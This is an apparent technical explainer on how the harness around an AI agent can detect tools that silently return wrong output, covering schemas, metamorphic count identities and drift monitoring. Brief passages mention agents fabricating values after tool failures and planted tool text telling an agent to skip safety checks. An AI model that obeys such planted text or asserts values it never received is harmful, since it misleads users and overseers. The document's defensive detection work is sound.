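# Detecting When an AI Agent's Tool Starts Returning Bad Output

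## How a working tool starts returning bad output

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools and reading their results. A tool is an external program or service, such as a search engine, a database, a file reader or a web API (an interface that lets one program request data from another). Agents depend on tools for information the model did not learn in training, such as today's prices, a customer's order history or the contents of a warehouse. A tool that has worked for months can start returning malformed, wrong or harmful output, often without an error message. The agent then builds on the bad output as it would on good output, unless something in the system catches it.

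### The agent, the tool and the harness

A language model produces text and cannot run a program itself, but its text can include a request for a tool. *How tool use works*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes the exchange. The developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema (a machine-readable statement of the fields, types and permitted values of a request or response). To use a tool, the model writes a structured request with the tool's name and arguments. Code outside the model runs the call, then sends the model a new request containing the original messages, the model's last reply and the tool's result. The cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer or stops for some other reason.

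Engineers call the surrounding code the harness, though the term has no fixed scope. Anthropic uses it in the glossary for its coding agent, Claude Code, to mean the tools, context management and execution environment together. In *What makes a harness a harness*, de Macedo (2026) defines it more strictly as a loop of reasoning, action and observation, an interface to tools, management of the context (the text the model reads at each step), and at least one control mechanism that does not depend on the model following instructions. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) uses the word more narrowly, for the code that runs the agent's tool calls. The narrow sense is the useful one here because that code handles a result before the model reads it, and can check it or hold it back. Some tools don't work this way. Anthropic's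 own web search, for example, runs on Anthropic's servers, which usually pass the results to the model before the developer's code receives them.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, a benchmark for e-commerce agents, write the loop as three equations. At step $t$ the agent $A$ chooses an action $a_t$ from the user's query $q$, the history so far $h_t$ and the set of tools $T$, which gives $a_t = A(q, h_t, T)$. The environment $E$ carries out the action and returns an observation, $o_t = E(a_t)$. The action and the observation then go on the end of the history, a step that the symbol $\oplus$ stands for:

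$$h_{t+1} = h_t \oplus (a_t, o_t)$$

The third equation does not test whether $o_t$ is correct, so a wrong result enters the history just as a right one does, and it stays there. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* points out that a model has no memory between calls. The harness therefore resends the history at each step, and the model rereads the bad value each time it decides what to do next.

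*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) estimated how often one such error leads to a wrong final answer. Each model attempted the same task twice. In one of the two runs, test code replaced one argument in the agent's first tool call with a wrong but valid one (Manchester instead of London, for example), so the agent received a well-formed result for the wrong query. Across 1,085 pairs of runs and seven models, the final answer was wrong in 52.4% of the clean runs and 74.5% of the altered ones. In 286 pairs, a correct outcome became incorrect, and in 157 of those the agent never repeated the call with the right argument. The size of the effect may not transfer to current systems, because the models are old, flaws in the harness kept some of them from running tools at all, and the experiment corrupted the request rather than the tool's output. But the agent is in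 the same situation as with a faulty tool, because its history contains a plausible value that does not answer its question.

Some wrong values do no damage. Zhang and colleagues planted wrong values at 167 points in recorded e-commerce workflows, and a language-model judge classified 146 of them as changing the business result. In a typical harmless case, the tool reported an average viewing time of 64 seconds instead of 77, or the reverse, but both figures exceeded the next step's 60-second threshold. Agents completed about 31% of tasks when the wrong value came early in the workflow and about 40% when it came late, although only 13 of the 167 points were late. Early errors probably do more harm because they can affect more steps. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) likewise traces confident false answers to the point where the agent first receives faulty data and accepts it, before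 retrying anything. Both findings are reasons to check a tool's result when it arrives rather than review the finished answer.

### Four questions about a failure

Studies of faulty tools measure different things under similar names, so it helps to separate four questions: whether the tool failed; whether the model, the harness or a person noticed; whether the reaction was right, for instance a retry, a switch to another tool, or an admission that the value is unknown; and whether the task still succeeded.

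The answers often differ. In the viewing times example, the tool failed, but the task still succeeded without anyone needing to notice. An agent can also notice a fault and then do nothing useful about it. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, therefore recorded noticing, change of plan and recovery separately, because an agent that never saw the problem needs a different remedy from one that saw it but found no way around it. Zhang and colleagues also recorded whether the agent went back to the tool that produced the suspect value. They found that some agents fetched usable evidence and still got the task wrong.

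An agent that reacts correctly to bad output may still leave the user without an answer. Dip and colleagues grade each answer as correct, wrong or unknown. A system that moves most of its answers from "wrong" to "unknown" has become safer without completing more tasks, and a single success rate would not show that improvement.

The questions about detection and task survival also need a baseline. An agent that flags every result would catch every fault, so a detection rate means little without the rate at which the agent flags good results. Task survival needs to be compared with fault-free runs because agents vary from run to run. Kraishan found that two fault-free runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so a run that ends badly after a fault might have ended badly without it.

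### Kinds of bad output

Bad output varies along four lines: whether it announces itself, whether it lasts, what is wrong with it, and whether somebody intended it.

A loud failure gives an explicit signal, such as a timeout or an error flag on the result. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes a format in which the harness can pass on the text of a connection error (HTTP 500, the web's status code for a server fault) with a field named is_error. The harness's code sets that field, so carelessly written code can hide a failure that the tool reported properly. In a silent failure, the tool reports success and its output looks normal, but the content is wrong or does not answer the request. For example, an API might drop a search filter and return a count of everything with the success code HTTP 200.

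Definitions of silent failure differ slightly. Zhang and colleagues count a failure as silent only if the tool returns a value that is plausible, fits the schema and is wrong in a way that matters to the task. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of scientific tools, also counts output that is merely incomplete or ambiguous, if nothing alerts the agent or user. Under that definition, a fairly benign API limit, such as a cap on the number of results, can cause a serious error when the agent treats a partial list as complete. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents report a failure honestly when the tool's response signals it, and that the presence or absence of this signal explains almost all of the variation in how often they assert a value they never received.

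Whether a retry is worthwhile depends on how long the fault lasts. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) combines loud and silent failures with transient and persistent ones to get four test conditions. A transient fault, such as a single timeout from a busy server, clears when the harness repeats the call. A persistent fault, such as a retired endpoint (the address at which an API responds), remains after a retry. If a persistent fault is also silent, retrying can mislead the agent, because the second answer matches the first and looks like confirmation.

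Bad output can be malformed, wrong in content, or harmful. Malformed output breaks the expected structure, with a missing field or text where a number belongs. Other output has the right structure but the wrong content. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of 36 kinds of agent failure, cites a search tool for the medical database PubMed that returned publications from 2024 when asked for papers from 2020. Code can catch that error by comparing the papers' dates with the request. Zhu and colleagues mention negative stock counts, which delayed inventory updates can produce. Any reader can see that a negative count is impossible, but a wrong count within the normal range isn't obvious. Harmful output can steer the agent into damaging acts. Zhou and colleagues describe planted text, such as an instruction to skip all safety checks, that spreads from one step of an agent's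 work to the next.

It can be hard to tell from a tool's output whether bad data is accidental or deliberate. A stale price is usually an accident, while fabricated feedback that someone plants in a personnel system, another case in *SHIELDA*, is hostile, but the agent receives both as ordinary data. The difference matters when designing checks, because only an attacker can adapt to them. One of the faults Dip and colleagues simulated is an API whose false counts all agree with one another, so a consistency check does not detect them.

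### Why a once reliable tool changes

The most commonly suspected cause is a vendor update, and tools for agents do change often. Many of them use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) traced the version histories of 515 MCP servers and found that 54.6% of the tools in the initial versions had since been modified or deprecated. They also tested remotely hosted servers every week for three months, during which the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. These figures show how much agents' tools change, but they are little evidence of how often tools fail silently, because many of the server failures produced explicit errors and a modified tool may still work.

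An update can change what a call means without making the call invalid. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, compared two versions of GitHub's MCP server. Given only a name for a new code repository, version 1.4 creates a private repository and version 1.3 creates a public one. If a rollback restores version 1.3, a model that has read the description of version 1.4 can correctly leave out the privacy setting and still create a public repository. The two descriptions differed, so a careful comparison could have caught this change. It could not have caught other changes, such as one between two releases of DBHub, a database connector. Given the same call in read-only mode, the older release altered the database and the newer one refused. Kim and Kang conclude that comparing schemas cannot reveal a change in the code behind an unchanged schema. Their cases concern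 the effects of actions more than the accuracy of answers, but the meaning of a query can change in the same way.

Renamed and retyped fields are a more ordinary cause. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026), a literature review, reports that the most frequent breaking change across 3,075 web APIs was a change in the type of a response field, with 23,048 occurrences in 714 of the APIs. Whether a rename causes an error depends on how strictly the receiving side checks names. If a vendor renames a search parameter and the server rejects unknown names, the agent gets an error and can look up the new name, but if the server ignores them, it returns unfiltered results without an error.

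Data can also go bad while the software stays the same. A cache, which stores earlier responses to save time, may keep returning last week's price in the correct format. Zhang and colleagues list stale data as an error type but did not test it, because an agent cannot recognise an outdated value without earlier or dated evidence to compare it with. A cache can also store an error page. If a supplier's website fails for a minute and the cache keeps the "service unavailable" page, a page-reading tool may return that text to the agent as the site's content, with a success code, for hours afterwards.

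The remaining cause is a compromised supplier. An attacker who controls a vendor's servers, its update channel or the data behind its tool can change what the agent receives without changing the tool's name, address or schema. The attacker may not need to falsify any data. Kim and Kang point out that someone who controls routing could withdraw the newer GitHub server while a call awaits approval, so that the older server executes the call.

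### The stock-lookup example

In a hypothetical example of silent failure, a retailer's agent has a stock-lookup tool that covers 400 products. Of these, 120 are in stock, including 30 in the Leeds warehouse. The tool takes filters and returns one count. For months the agent has used it to count the products in stock in Leeds, and the tool has returned the right number for the day.

Then the vendor updates the tool, and it begins to ignore the warehouse filter. The agent asks about Leeds, where the true figure is 30, and receives 120. The response has a success code, the right structure, and a single whole number between 0 and 400, as a correct response would. The failure is silent, accidental, wrong in content, and persistent, so a second call returns 120 again. If the agent then decides whether Leeds needs a delivery, it plans as if the warehouse had four times as many available products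 as it does, and the wrong figure stays in its context for every later decision.

The case closely follows the main experiment of Dip and colleagues, in which agents query a catalogue of 400 records. The catalogue returns only counts, so agents cannot check a filter by reading the records. Dip and colleagues also found that it is not rare for live services to behave this way. For example, the gene database of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information expects the species inside the search term and ignores a separate "organism=human" parameter.

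The number 120 also correctly answers a broader question: how many products does the retailer have in stock anywhere? An engineer who tested the updated tool with that question would see it pass.

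## What can be proved from a response and a few extra queries

The harness can test a tool's response before the model reads it. The tests that take the least work use only the response, others compare it with the request, and the strongest send the tool further queries. Many of these tests are exact checks, which every correct response must pass. Failing one proves a fault if the check's assumptions hold, but a wrong response can still pass. In the stock-lookup example, the wrong answer of 120 passes every exact check on that response alone, and two extra queries reveal the error.

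### Parsing and schemas

The weakest test is whether the response parses, meaning a program can read it in the expected format. Most web APIs use JSON, a text format that stores data in named fields. Parsing catches a response that breaks off halfway or a web page sent in place of data. But any valid JSON passes, even an empty object.

A schema is stricter. The usual language for writing one is JSON Schema, which Dusseault, Wright and Andrews (2026), in *JSON Schema*, are preparing as an internet standard. A schema for the stock-lookup tool could look like this:

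```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "count": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 400 }
  },
  "required": ["count"]
}
```

The following response parses but fails the schema:

```json
{ "count": "120" }
```

The response fails because the quotation marks make 120 text, and the schema requires a whole number. A count of −3 or 401 would also fail, as would a response that named the field "total" instead of "count". The renamed field would fail because of the line that begins with "required". *JSON Schema Validation* (Wright, Andrews and Hutton, 2020) treats every field as optional in a schema without this line, so a vendor could rename the field and the response would still pass.

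Most of these rules compare one value with a constant in the schema, such as a maximum, so they cannot test whether a delivery date falls after the order date. They may not even check that a date field contains a date. Wright and colleagues require validators (the programs that apply schemas) to leave enforcement of the "format" keyword off by default, so a value such as "last Tuesday" normally passes.

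Schemas also do little to constrain what a value means. *Tools* (2026), a page in the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol standard, includes a sample schema for a weather tool. A note on the temperature field gives the unit as Celsius, but a validator can check only that the value is a number. If the tool switched to Fahrenheit, it would return 72.5 instead of 22.5, and the output would still pass validation. The humidity field holds a percentage but has no upper limit, so 650 would also pass.

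### Who enforces output schemas

In MCP, an output schema is optional. If a tool has one, the server that runs the tool must return structured results that conform to it, and the client (the software on the agent's side, usually part of the harness) should validate them. In such specifications, "should" marks a recommendation, so a client that skips validation can still comply with the standard. This is awkward for detecting a broken tool, because the binding requirement falls on the server, which is the part that has gone wrong.

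Validation can also miss errors in what the model reads. An MCP result has a field for structured data and a field for text, and the specification recommends that tools with structured results repeat the data as text for older clients. The output schema covers only the structured copy, so a harness that validates that copy but passes the text to the model won't detect a discrepancy between them. A vendor can also change the schema and the output in the same update, and a harness that always loads the latest schema will then accept a renamed field that the agent does not expect.

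False alarms are also possible. The July 2026 specification allows structured data to be any JSON value, so the stock-lookup tool could correctly return the bare number 120. According to a Model Context Protocol proposal on this change, older clients may reject anything other than a JSON object.

Most tools have no output schema. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) examined 1,856 MCP tools and found that only 234, about 13%, had an output schema, although all had an input schema. *Structured Content vs Content*, a survey of the code of 22 popular MCP servers, found three that send structured data and 18 that send only text. Eight of the 18 send JSON as text, which a harness can parse and test against its own schema. The other ten turn the data into prose, markdown or something similar, which is harder to test. The remaining server,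 from the database company Supabase, has output schemas in its code, but a shared library removes them before they reach the client. The 22 servers were chosen partly for variety, so the proportions are only a rough guide, but a developer who wants schema validation will usually have to write the schema.

### Possible values and agreement with the request

A schema can rule out a negative count, but it takes ordinary code to catch some other impossible values, such as percentages in a breakdown that add up to 140 or a parcel that arrives before it was dispatched. These limits are reliable only while the facts behind them are correct. If a check caps the product count at 400 because a retailer sells 400 products, it could reject a correct response once the retailer adds another.

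Code can also compare the response with the request. For a list of records, it can check that every record meets the filter, none appears twice, and the number of records matches the tool's reported total. Segura, Parejo and colleagues (2018), in *Metamorphic Testing of RESTful Web APIs*, found all three kinds of failure in YouTube's live API. A search for videos published before 1 May 2015 returned one from 25 May, and a search within 100 kilometres of New York returned a video from 212 kilometres away. Duplicates appeared in 2% of test cases, and in 21.6% of those that allowed up to 500 results instead of the usual 50.

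The third test was not exact for YouTube. In one search, the API reported a total of 3,899 results but returned 16 videos. After complaints about such mismatches, YouTube's developers had changed the documentation to describe the total as an approximation, so a mismatch no longer proves a fault. The Spanish version still presented the total as the actual number of results.

Checking each record can find records that should not be in a list, but not missing ones. If a tool dropped half of the Leeds products, the remaining records would all still be in Leeds, without duplicates, and the reported total might shrink to match. If a tool returns only a count, there are no records to check. Some APIs repeat the request's filters in the response, but this is weak evidence that the filters were applied, because a server can copy "Leeds" into its reply without filtering by it.

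### Why a wrong number can pass every check on the response

A check that reads only the request and the response cannot catch the stock-lookup fault without also rejecting some correct answers. Let $q$ be the request, $r$ the response, $w$ the true state of the warehouses, and $f(q, w)$ the correct answer in that state. The check is a function $V(q, r)$ that accepts or rejects. If $V$ never rejects a correct answer, it must accept $f(q, w)$ for every possible state $w$. In one possible state, all 120 in-stock products are in Leeds, so $V$ must accept 120 as an answer to the Leeds question. Only 30 are in Leeds today, but $q$ and $r$ are the same in both states, so $V$ also accepts 120 today.

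A more capable model in place of $V$ would face the same limit unless it had other information. Told that the Leeds warehouse had room for only 60 products, for example, it could rule out the state in which 120 is correct. Dip and colleagues make the same point about their simulated faults. Each faulty response is well formed and consistent with itself, so exposing it takes further queries to the same API. These help because the tool then has to return several numbers that fit together.

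### The count identity

Take two conditions, $A$ and $B$. Every record that meets $A$ either meets $B$ or does not, and no record does both. The records that meet $A$ therefore fall into two groups without overlap, and the sizes of the groups add up:

$$N(A \land B) + N(A \land \neg B) = N(A)$$

$N$ is the count that a correct tool returns, $\land$ means "and", and $\neg$ means "not". In the stock-lookup example, $A$ is "in stock" and $B$ is "in the Leeds warehouse". A correct tool returns 30 for Leeds, 90 for everywhere else, and 120 without a warehouse filter, so the first two counts add up to the third. The updated tool ignores the warehouse filter and returns 120 for all three queries, so the first two counts add up to 240 instead of 120. The harness can detect this mismatch without knowing how many products are really in Leeds.

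If the tool ignores $B$ in both of the queries that include it, the identity becomes $N(A) + N(A) = N(A)$, which holds only if $N(A)$ is zero. In that case the correct answer is also zero, because every subset of an empty group is empty. So checking the identity detects the error whenever it changes the answer.

For a query with $k$ conditions, Dip and colleagues' harness repeats the test for each condition, which takes $2k$ extra queries. Testing only one condition could miss a fault in another. Suppose the tool applied the warehouse filter but ignored "in stock", and 100 of the 400 products belong to Leeds, whether in stock or not. Splitting on the warehouse gives 100 + 300 = 400, so the identity holds even though the reported 100 is wrong. Splitting on stock status gives 100 + 100 = 200, but the sum should equal the Leeds total of 100.

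The table applies several faults to the same products. The first five faults, and the prefix matching, are types that Dip and colleagues simulated.

| What the tool does | In stock in Leeds | In stock elsewhere | All in stock | Does the identity hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works correctly | 30 | 90 | 120 | Yes |
| Ignores the warehouse filter | 120 | 120 | 120 | No: 240 ≠ 120 |
| Caps every count at 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | No: 10 ≠ 5 |
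| Adds one to every count | 31 | 91 | 121 | No: 122 ≠ 121 |
| Joins conditions with "or" instead of "and" | 190 | 330 | 120 | No: 520 ≠ 120 |
| Drops the word "not" | 30 | 30 | 120 | No: 60 ≠ 120 |
| Matches prefixes, so "Leeds" includes a "Leeds North" warehouse with 15 products | 45 | 75 | 120 | Yes |
| Uses yesterday's data | 34 | 91 | 125 | Yes |
| Returns zero for everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

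A failed identity proves that at least one of the three counts is wrong, but not which one. When the tool drops the word "not", the reported figure of 30 is right and the wrong count comes from one of the harness's own queries, so rejecting the figure would discard a correct answer.

The faults in the last three rows pass because the identity tests only whether the counts are consistent with one another. It holds whenever a tool counts correctly over a fixed set of records, with a fixed meaning for each condition, even if the set or the meaning is wrong. The test therefore can't detect stale data, however many conditions the harness splits on, because counts taken from yesterday's stock are also consistent with one another.

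### Metamorphic testing

The count identity is an example of metamorphic testing, which Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) introduced in *Metamorphic Testing* for programs that have no practical oracle, or source of correct answers. The tester takes an input that the program has apparently handled correctly, derives new inputs from it, and checks whether the outputs relate to each other as they should.

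One example from Chen and colleagues is a program that finds a number's position in the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40. A faulty version correctly returns position 6 for 25, so that answer alone does not reveal the fault. Searches for the neighbouring numbers, 18 and 40, should return 5 and 7, but the program finds neither because it skips an element whenever it moves right. Chen and colleagues intended the method for live systems as well as pre-release testing, provided the extra queries do not modify the live database.

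Segura and colleagues adapted the method to web APIs and described six patterns that recur in them. Two queries may have to return the same items in any order (equivalence) or in the same order (equality). A narrower filter should return a subset of the original results. Filters that exclude each other, such as two publication years, should return no items in common. If filters divide up all the results, their lists should combine into the complete list. Two write operations with different inputs should produce records that differ only in the expected fields.

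The count identity is the complete-list pattern applied to totals, and Segura and colleagues found that Spotify violated it. A search for albums with the word "mended" returned 27. Adding "AND with" returned 1 and adding "NOT with" returned 25, so one album was missing from both results. Spotify also violated the subset pattern. A search for "banana boat" returned 35 albums, but limiting it to albums playable in Spain returned 45. Across Spotify and YouTube, they wrote 60 such relations, ran 4,720 tests and found 11 problems, 10 of which were confirmed by developers or other users.

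They also planted 317 faults in four small APIs that students had written, and their tests detected 302. This 95% detection rate may not hold for other tools, because the tests were specific to each API and the planted faults were small changes to its code. Of the 15 missed faults, eight changed how one API generated identifiers, which affected every output alike. The other seven made the API return either nothing or everything, whatever the query. Such outputs satisfy many relations. An empty list, for example, is a subset of another empty list.

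### Other exact checks

The value-swap check takes only one extra query and, unlike the count identity, doesn't need an API that can express "not". The harness repeats the request with a different value, such as Bristol instead of Leeds. An unchanged count suggests that the tool ignored the filter. Dip and colleagues class this check as exact, which slightly overstates its reliability, because two warehouses can hold the same number of products. A made-up warehouse name would avoid this coincidence, since a correct tool should return zero or an error for it. Both versions miss a filter that the tool applies wrongly, because the count still changes.

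If an API publishes a list of its parameters, the harness can refuse to send a request that contains any other parameter. This catches a misspelt filter name, but it would not help with the stock-lookup tool, whose warehouse filter keeps its published name but stops working. It also misses a misspelt value, or a filter written inside a search string.

Long lists allow a few more checks. Successive pages should not overlap, sorted results should be in order, and the number of results should not depend on the page size. In 2016, Spotify's API failed the page-size test when a search for "redhouse" returned 21 albums with pages of 20 and 27 with pages of 30. Either total would have looked plausible to an agent counting the albums. Spotify fixed the fault about two weeks after Segura and colleagues reported it.

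When an agent changes data, the harness can read the record back and compare it with what the agent wrote. Segura and colleagues found that YouTube's API marked every uploaded video as embeddable on other websites, even if the uploader had asked for the opposite. Reading the setting back would reveal this error. The comparison has to allow for the few seconds YouTube takes to process an upload, and for up to 15 properties of a video, such as the addresses of its preview images, that differ on every call. A read-back also comes too late to prevent the action. With the GitHub tool that creates a public repository when the agent expects a private one, it would reveal the mistake only after the repository was public. The harness can't check writes by swapping values instead, because the second call would make another real payment or booking.

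Many tools allow none of these checks on their results. Dip and colleagues classified 84 operations from the documentation of 13 public APIs and judged that 61 allow an exact check. These include all 43 search and list operations but only 5 of the 16 that fetch a record by its identifier. The count identity applies to 25 of the 84. These APIs are well documented, and Dip and colleagues expect exact checks to be possible less often for undocumented tools and tools that return free text.

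### Where proof stops

The count identity assumes that every condition is either true or false for every record, but real databases have missing values. In SQL, the standard database language, a comparison with a missing value gives NULL, which is neither true nor false, and a search returns only the records for which its condition is true. Suppose 6 of the 120 in-stock products have no warehouse on record. They match neither "in Leeds" nor "not in Leeds", so a correct tool returns counts of 30 and 84, which add up to 114 instead of 120.

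Rigger and Su (2020), in *Finding Bugs in Database Systems via Query Partitioning*, handle this case with a third query. They split the original query into three, which return the records where the condition is true, where its negation is true, and where the condition is NULL. They then check whether the combined results match the original. For the stock-lookup tool, the three parts add up to 120 (30 + 84 + 6). Rigger and Su developed the technique to test database software. They found 175 bugs in widely used systems such as MySQL and SQLite, including 77 that produced wrong results instead of errors or crashes. In one bug reported to MySQL, a query returned a count of 25 while its three parts added up to 2,525. The method is still a standard point of comparison, and *A Set-Theoretic Approach to Detecting Logic Bugs in DBMS Inner Join Optimizations* (2026) measures a newer technique against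 it.

Dip and colleagues use only the two-way split, so their check could reject a correct count when a field has missing values. The three-way split would fix this, but it requires searching for records with no warehouse, which not every API supports.

The identity also assumes that the data don't change during the three queries. Suppose the tool correctly returns 30 for Leeds, and one of those products then sells out. The other two queries return 90 and 119, so a correct tool fails the check. Segura and colleagues reran each failed test and counted the failure only if it recurred. This works when the data change only occasionally, but if totals change every second, a correct tool can fail twice in a row. The identity held on all 25 live queries that Dip and colleagues tried, which is too few to show how often changing data would cause a false alarm.

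Changing data can also hide a fault. iNaturalist, a service for recording wildlife sightings, ignores dates in the wrong format and returns an unfiltered count. In Dip and colleagues' tests, four such counts passed the value-swap check because the live total changed slightly between the two queries, making the filter appear to work.

A hostile vendor can pass all of these checks. Suppose the tool takes its answers from an invented catalogue in which Leeds has 60 of the 120 in-stock products. The counts add up (60 + 60 = 120), different warehouses give different totals, and every record in a list meets the filter. As with a single response, if all the responses would be correct in some possible state of the warehouses, no exact check on them can reject them, however many queries the harness sends. Detecting the fraud requires outside evidence, such as a physical count of the shelves or a record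 of what the tool returned before the change.

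## Spotting a change from a tool's past behaviour

The stock-lookup tool's wrong answer of 120 for Leeds passes every exact check on that response, but it looks suspicious next to earlier responses. If the Leeds count has stayed between 20 and 45 for six months, 120 means either a very unusual delivery or a fault. The record isn't enough to determine which, so a learned check, which the harness infers from past good responses, will sometimes flag a correct response. Whether a learned check is worth having depends on how often it does this, how quickly it catches a fault, and how common faults are.

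### What to record

For each call, the harness can store the request, the time and a few measurements of the response. Any of these measurements can change for harmless reasons.

| Measurement | Fault it can reveal | Harmless change that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Response size | A truncated response, or an error page in place of data | Questions about topics with longer documents |
| Share of empty results | A search index that failed to load | More questions about rare items |
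| Missing or null fields | A renamed field | Records that never had a value there |
| Distribution of values | A new unit, or an ignored filter | A seasonal change in prices or stock |
| Latency (response time) | An old cache answering for the live service | A quieter network |
| Share of responses failing a check | Any fault that the check covers | Unusual but valid requests |

In *TrustShiftProbe*, Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) built a monitor called SHIELD (unrelated to the *SHIELDA* catalogue) from measurements like these. SHIELD compares each response with the tool's earlier calls in the same session. It flags an empty result from a tool that used to return data, a field that has become null, an unusual number of records, or a number far outside the earlier range. A language model then reviews the responses that weren't flagged. On simulated servers that behaved well at first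 and then turned hostile, SHIELD flagged 7.7% of good responses, and its classification accuracy averaged 66.2%.

SHIELD did badly on genuine data about the wrong thing, such as another company's share figures, because real data have normal sizes, fields and ranges. Agents adopted those answers in 90.6% of sessions without SHIELD and in 74.0% with it. The stock-lookup fault would be hard to detect for the same reason. The tool has often returned 120 for the whole company, so a monitor would detect the error only if it kept a separate range for Leeds.

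A narrower check can avoid most false alarms. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) compared each result with the shapes its tool can return. The check flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs and caught 46% of the cases where test code had corrupted the content, nearly always within one step.

### Setting a baseline

A monitor compares a tool's new responses with a baseline of past ones. The baseline has to include the tool's ordinary variation, or the monitor will report noise as change. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sent the same requests to 59 live tools three times at the start and again a day later. By then 12 tools had returned something different, but only four had changed by more than their first three responses had varied.

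A baseline comparison also needs enough new data. A common measure is the population stability index, which sorts values into ranges and compares each range's share of the baseline, $b_i$, with its current share, $c_i$:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (c_i - b_i)\ln\frac{c_i}{b_i}$$

In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring in which nothing changed. With ten ranges and the usual alarm threshold of 0.2, the index raised a false alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on 29 days with 100, and on an average of 1.6 days with 200. With 50 records, each range holds only about five, so chance alone can change its share substantially. A tool with 20 calls a day would take ten days to collect 200 records.

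The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, averaged less than one false alarm in 30 days at every batch size. Its 5% significance level would suggest 1.5, so live data may well produce more. Few false alarms are not enough to recommend a method, however. Singh also tried maximum mean discrepancy, which rarely raised a false alarm but missed nearly all the real shifts.

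A baseline that always covers the past week adapts to the seasons, but a slowly developing fault also becomes part of it. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the responses of a tool that recommends Amazon Web Services documentation differed from its original ones by 0.10 after a day, 0.54 after 22 days and 1.00, the maximum, by day 55. Comparison with a fixed baseline shows that whole change, while a weekly comparison shows only the change since the previous week. It is safer to keep both a fixed and a rolling baseline. *MOSS* (Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for product search and recommendations at the US retailer Target that tracks abrupt and gradual changes separately.

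Baselines don't transfer well between systems. Dubey calibrated a monitor of agents' step-by-step behaviour on one model and applied it to another model doing matching tasks. Until Dubey recalibrated it on the new model, the monitor raised a false alarm on 75% of healthy runs and was little better than guessing at telling good runs from bad ones. That monitor covered the whole agent, not just its tools. But a new model also sends its tools different requests, so a developer who changes the model should expect to rebuild the tools' baselines.

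### Telling a bad tool from different questions

Suppose a product search returns nothing for 2% of questions about current products and 20% of questions about discontinued ones. If discontinued products make up a tenth of the questions, the overall empty-result rate is 3.8%. If a recall then raises their share to half, the rate rises to 11%, even though the tool works as before.

The remedy is to compare calls with past calls of the same type. In this example, the rate for each type of product stays at 2% or 20%, which suggests that the questions changed and not the tool. If the rate for current products had jumped to 11%, a change in the mix of products could not explain it. Nesen and colleagues keep a separate history for each kind of recommendation, and the literature review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) includes checks on subgroups among the established techniques.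 However, each group has fewer calls, which brings back the problem of small samples.

Even with grouping, a change in a tool's output can come from a change in the world. If a supplier fails and half the current products sell out, a tool that works correctly will return more empty results for the same questions.

### Adding up weak evidence with CUSUM

One flag from a learned check means little, but several close together mean a good deal. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running score of the evidence. Let $p_0$ be the share of good responses that the check flags, and $p_1$ the share it flags once the tool has a fault. After call $t$, the score is

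$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ell_t), \qquad S_0 = 0$$

$$\ell_t = \begin{cases} \ln(p_1/p_0) & \text{if the check flags the response} \\ \ln\big((1-p_1)/(1-p_0)\big) & \text{if the response passes} \end{cases}$$

The harness raises an alarm when $S_t$ reaches a chosen threshold. Each step $\ell_t$ measures how much better a fault explains the result than normal operation does. Without the floor at zero, a long run of good results would push $S_t$ far below zero and delay the alarm for a new fault.

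A check might flag 1% of good responses and 10% of responses after a fault. Each flag then adds $\ln(0.10/0.01) = 2.30$ to the score, and each pass adds $\ln(0.90/0.99) = -0.095$. If the threshold is 7 and the check flags calls 8, 15, 21 and 30 after a fault begins, the score stays at zero until call 8, when it rises to 2.30. Six passes reduce it to 1.73, and the flag on call 15 raises it to 4.03. It reaches 5.86 on call 21, falls to 5.10 over the next eight passes, and rises to 7.40 on call 30, which triggers the alarm. After a single false flag, the score would return to zero within 25 passes in a row.

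Detection in that run was slightly faster than average. After the fault, the score rises by an average of $0.1 \times 2.30 - 0.9 \times 0.095 = 0.1445$ per call, so it takes about $7/0.1445 \approx 48$ calls to reach 7. While the tool is healthy, the average step is −0.07, which keeps the score near zero.

*Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (2026) proves that with a threshold of $h$, the average run before a false alarm is at least $e^h$ calls. The threshold here is 7, which guarantees an average of at least $e^7$, or about 1,100 calls. The true average is roughly 30,000, because three flags add up to only 6.91, so an alarm takes at least four in fairly quick succession. Raising the threshold by one multiplies the guaranteed minimum by 2.7 and delays detection by about seven calls. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that when $p_0$ and $p_1$ are known, CUSUM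 has the shortest possible worst-case delay for a given rate of false alarms.

Nobody knows $p_1$ in advance, because it depends on the fault. *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026), a set of university course slides, explains that each version of the test suits one size of shift. In the worked case, a fault that raised the flag rate to 3% would usually go undetected, because the score drifts upwards only if the rate exceeds about 4%. A fault that made the check flag every response would trigger the alarm on the fourth call. CUSUM can't detect a fault that doesn't change the flag rate, however many calls the harness records.

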